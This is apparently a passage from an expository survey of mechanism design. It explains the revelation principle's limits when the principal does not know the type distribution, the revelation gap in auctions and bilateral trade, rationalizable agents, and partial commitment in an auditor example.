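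If agent 2 said "high" much more than half the time, agent 1 would always say "high" to win the bet, and agent 2 would then switch to "low". With large enough stakes, both must say "high" about half the time in any equilibrium. Each agent then faces the same mix of reports as he would if the other were honest. He cares about the other's report only because it affects the outcome, so he strictly prefers to be honest. This rules out even the equilibrium in which both agents always lie.

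The bets cost the principal nothing on average, but they work only if the agents can pay large sums and don't mind the risk.

### When the principal does not know the distribution

So far the principal has known how likely each type is. Whitmeyer also considers a principal who knows only a set of possible type distributions, while the agents know the true one. Suppose that she must choose A or B and gets 1 if her choice matches agent 2's type and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 has no private type and shares the principal's preferences. Agent 2 always prefers A. The probability that agent 2's type is A is either 0.8 or 0.2, and only the agents know which.

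If the principal lets agent 1 choose, he picks the likelier type and is right 80 per cent of the time under either distribution. A direct mechanism asks only for types. Agent 1 has none to report, and agent 2 would always give the answer most likely to lead to A, so the principal has to choose A with a fixed probability. If she always chooses A, for instance, she is right 80 per cent of the time under one distribution and 20 per cent under the other. Only a principal who assumes the favourable distribution would think this as good as letting agent 1 choose.

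If the designer doesn't know the distribution of types, the revelation principle therefore requires her to be optimistic about the distribution as well as the equilibrium. It also requires every distribution she considers possible to give the agents the same beliefs about each other. If at least two agents have private types, she must then know the distribution. She can avoid these extra requirements by asking the agents to report the distribution along with their types, so that she needs to be optimistic only about the equilibrium.

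### The revelation gap

The proof of the revelation principle has the principal play the agents' old strategies for them, and those strategies usually depend on the distribution of types. Feng and Hartline (2018), in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)*, introduced the revelation gap to measure what a designer who does not know the distribution loses by insisting on truthful mechanisms. They judged a mechanism by the smallest share it achieves, under any distribution, of what a designer who knew the distribution could achieve. In the version of Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*,

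revelation gap = 1 − (best guaranteed share from truthful mechanisms) / (best guaranteed share from any mechanism).

Feng and Hartline studied how to give an object to the bidder who values it most when all bidders have the same limited budget. In an all-pay auction the highest bidder wins and everyone pays what they bid. Under a regularity condition on the distribution of values, this auction has one equilibrium, and no mechanism does better without paying the bidders. The auctioneer does not need to know the distribution, because the bidders take it into account when they bid. A truthful mechanism designed without knowing the distribution has to be truthful for every distribution, which with two bidders means that truth must be a dominant strategy. For two bidders with budgets of 1 and values uniform on [0, 5.5], such a mechanism achieves at most 99 per cent of the best possible result.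 The best known guarantee for a truthful mechanism is about 37 per cent, so the worst-case loss from requiring truthfulness is between 1 and about 63 per cent.

The gap can also be total. Suppose a seller with a private cost c and a buyer with a private value v want to trade, and a mediator wants to achieve as much of the gains from trade as she can without subsidising them. She can toss a coin to decide who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The proposer gets at least as much as he would under any other mechanism. Each side proposes half the time, so together they get at least half of what the best mechanism for the distributions of c and v would achieve.

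Hartline gives a short proof that no truthful mechanism guarantees any share of the gains from trade. Suppose a truthful mechanism traded with probability at least ρ whenever v exceeds c, and take a pair of types for which the probability is exactly ρ. The buyer could claim a value just above c. He would still trade with probability at least ρ, and would pay no more than about c when he traded, so reporting truthfully must give him at least ρ(v − c). The same reasoning gives the seller at least ρ(v − c). Their payoffs would total at least 2ρ(v − c), but their trade creates only ρ(v − c).

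Feng, Hartline and Li (2021), in *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples*, found a gap for revenue too. They study a seller who does not know the distribution of buyers' values but observes one value drawn from it, such as what a past customer would have paid. If the distribution has no heavy tail, setting a price based on this sample guarantees her at most about 65 per cent of the best revenue. She can guarantee at least 77 per cent by instead asking the buyer, before he sees the sample, whether he will pay 0.824 times whatever it turns out to be. The buyer knows the average value and says yes if 0.824 times that average is below his own value.

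These comparisons leave out mechanisms that ask the agents what the distribution is and check their answers against each other. In theory, such mechanisms can come arbitrarily close to what an informed designer would achieve. Feng and Hartline dismiss them as fragile and impractical because such mechanisms rely too heavily on the equilibrium model being literally true.

### Agents who may not play an equilibrium at all

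In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, everyone's beliefs about the others' strategies are correct. If agents have never met and nobody has told them what to expect, their beliefs may be wrong. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce proposed a weaker requirement in 1984. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the others' strategies, where those strategies are themselves best replies to beliefs of this kind.

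In Whitmeyer's game without C, each agent will do whatever they expect the other to do, lie or be honest, so both strategies are rationalizable. If one agent expects honesty and the other expects lies, the principal gets 1, which is less than in any equilibrium.

Hammond proved a revelation principle for such agents. Each agent reports his type and his beliefs, including those about the others' types and strategies, about their beliefs, and so on without end. The direct mechanism then does what someone with that type and those beliefs would have done. In the example, an agent would report "my type is 0 and I expect the other to lie", and the mechanism would submit a lie for him. Reporting truthfully is then rationalizable, by the same argument as before. Hammond extended this to agents who use a simplified model of the game, as long as they choose their best strategy within it.

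This version loses much of what made the principle useful, because the modeller no longer has a short list of types and the incentive constraints depend on an outsider's opinion of what the agents believe. Beliefs don't matter if every agent has a dominant strategy, or in Whitmeyer's game with C, where telling the truth is the only rationalizable strategy.

### A rule that binds some of the time

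In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) judges each mechanism by its worst informative equilibrium. An equilibrium is informative if the agent does not always send the same message. The principal is bound to her rule with some probability, and otherwise does what she thinks best after hearing the message.

Suppose an auditor gives a bank a score between 0 and 1. The bank is weak or strong with equal probability. The auditor wants to give 0 to a weak bank and 1 to a strong one, and she loses the square of her error. Both types want a high score and value a score of a at √a. If she ignores what the bank says, she gives 0.5 and loses 0.25.

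If the auditor is fully committed, both types of bank will send whichever message brings better terms. To learn anything, she must make the bank indifferent between the messages, but an indifferent bank has no reason not to answer at random. Full commitment therefore cannot guarantee her more than she would get without asking.

Now consider Iakovlev's example of a rule that binds half the time. When it binds, the auditor gives 0 to a bank that says "weak" and 1 to one that says "strong". When it does not bind, she gives a score equal to her belief that the bank is strong, which we can write as μ(weak) or μ(strong) depending on the message. The bank will use both messages only if they are worth the same:

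½ × 0 + ½√μ(weak) = ½ × 1 + ½√μ(strong).

The square roots must differ by 1, so μ(weak) = 1 and μ(strong) = 0. In the only informative equilibrium, the strong bank says "weak" and the weak bank says "strong".

The auditor learns the bank's type, but her loss is 0.5, twice what it would be if she ignored the bank, because the rule gives exactly the wrong score whenever it binds. She can reduce this loss by binding herself more often and making the fixed terms more alike. If the rule binds 99 per cent of the time, the fixed terms for the two messages need to differ by only about 0.01 in value to the bank.

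The rest of the improvement comes from the bank's dislike of risk. The best rule under full commitment gives a score of 0.42 to a bank that says it is weak. A bank that says it is strong gets 2/3 with probability 0.79 and 0 otherwise. The two offers are worth the same to the bank, but the lottery has a higher average score, so it suits the strong bank. The rule that binds 99 per cent of the time uses almost the same terms but swaps which report gets the lottery.

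| Auditor's rule | What the bank does | Auditor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the bank | nothing | 0.250 |
| Best rule, always binds | tells the truth | 0.235 |
| Best rule, always binds | answers at random | 0.290 |
| Binds half the time, scores of 0 and 1 | swaps the labels | 0.500 |
| Binds 99% of the time, similar terms | swaps the labels | 0.239 |
| Binds 99% of the time, similar terms | always sends the better-paid message | 0.256 |

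As the probability that the rule binds approaches 1, the auditor's loss in the only informative equilibrium approaches 0.235. Iakovlev proves that, with two types, partial commitment can generally secure the full-commitment optimum in this way. With more than two types, it usually secures less, and the best mechanism uses only a yes-or-no question. In an insurance example with three types, the insurer's payoff is 0.21 without communication, 0.23 in the worst informative equilibrium and 0.27 at the full-commitment optimum.

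The result depends on assuming that the banks do not pool. If both pool by always saying "strong" under the rule that binds half the time, each gets a payoff of about 0.85, compared with 0.5 in the informative equilibrium, so both have good reason to do so. Iakovlev acknowledges that no mechanism of this kind can eliminate pooling and cites evidence that people tend to avoid it. The last row of the table shows that pooling does little harm when the rule binds 99 per cent of the time. Iakovlev interprets the probability that the rule binds as the share of cases that an algorithm decides, with people deciding the rest.

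### Zero value in one equilibrium

The theorems on when commitment has no value also guarantee the principal only one good equilibrium, and others may be much worse. In the example of the professor who may hide letters of acceptance or rejection from a dean, one equilibrium matches the dean's optimal policy. She pays 90 for an acceptance and 50 for no letters, and her average squared error is 294. In another equilibrium, the professor never shows any letters, the dean pays the average value of 60, and her average squared error is 594. The professor has no reason to show an acceptance, because the dean would suspect him of hiding a rejection and pay 42.

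If the dean could commit to paying 90 and 50, the professor would show his acceptance whenever he had one, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. Commitment also removes bad equilibria whenever the condition of the general theorem holds, because a committed principal then gets her best payoff whichever best reply the agent chooses. Commitment can therefore help a principal who worries about the wrong equilibrium, even when its value is zero according to the theorem. By contrast, the payoff of Iakovlev's auditor depends heavily on which best reply an indifferent bank chooses.

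Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry rule out the dean's bad equilibrium by considering only truth-leaning equilibria. In these, the agent shows all his evidence when he is indifferent, and the principal takes unexpected evidence at face value. So the dean would pay 102 to a professor who unexpectedly showed an acceptance, believing he had no rejection to hide. But Jiang (2020) shows in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist if the principal has only finitely many actions, as a dean with a fixed salary scale would.
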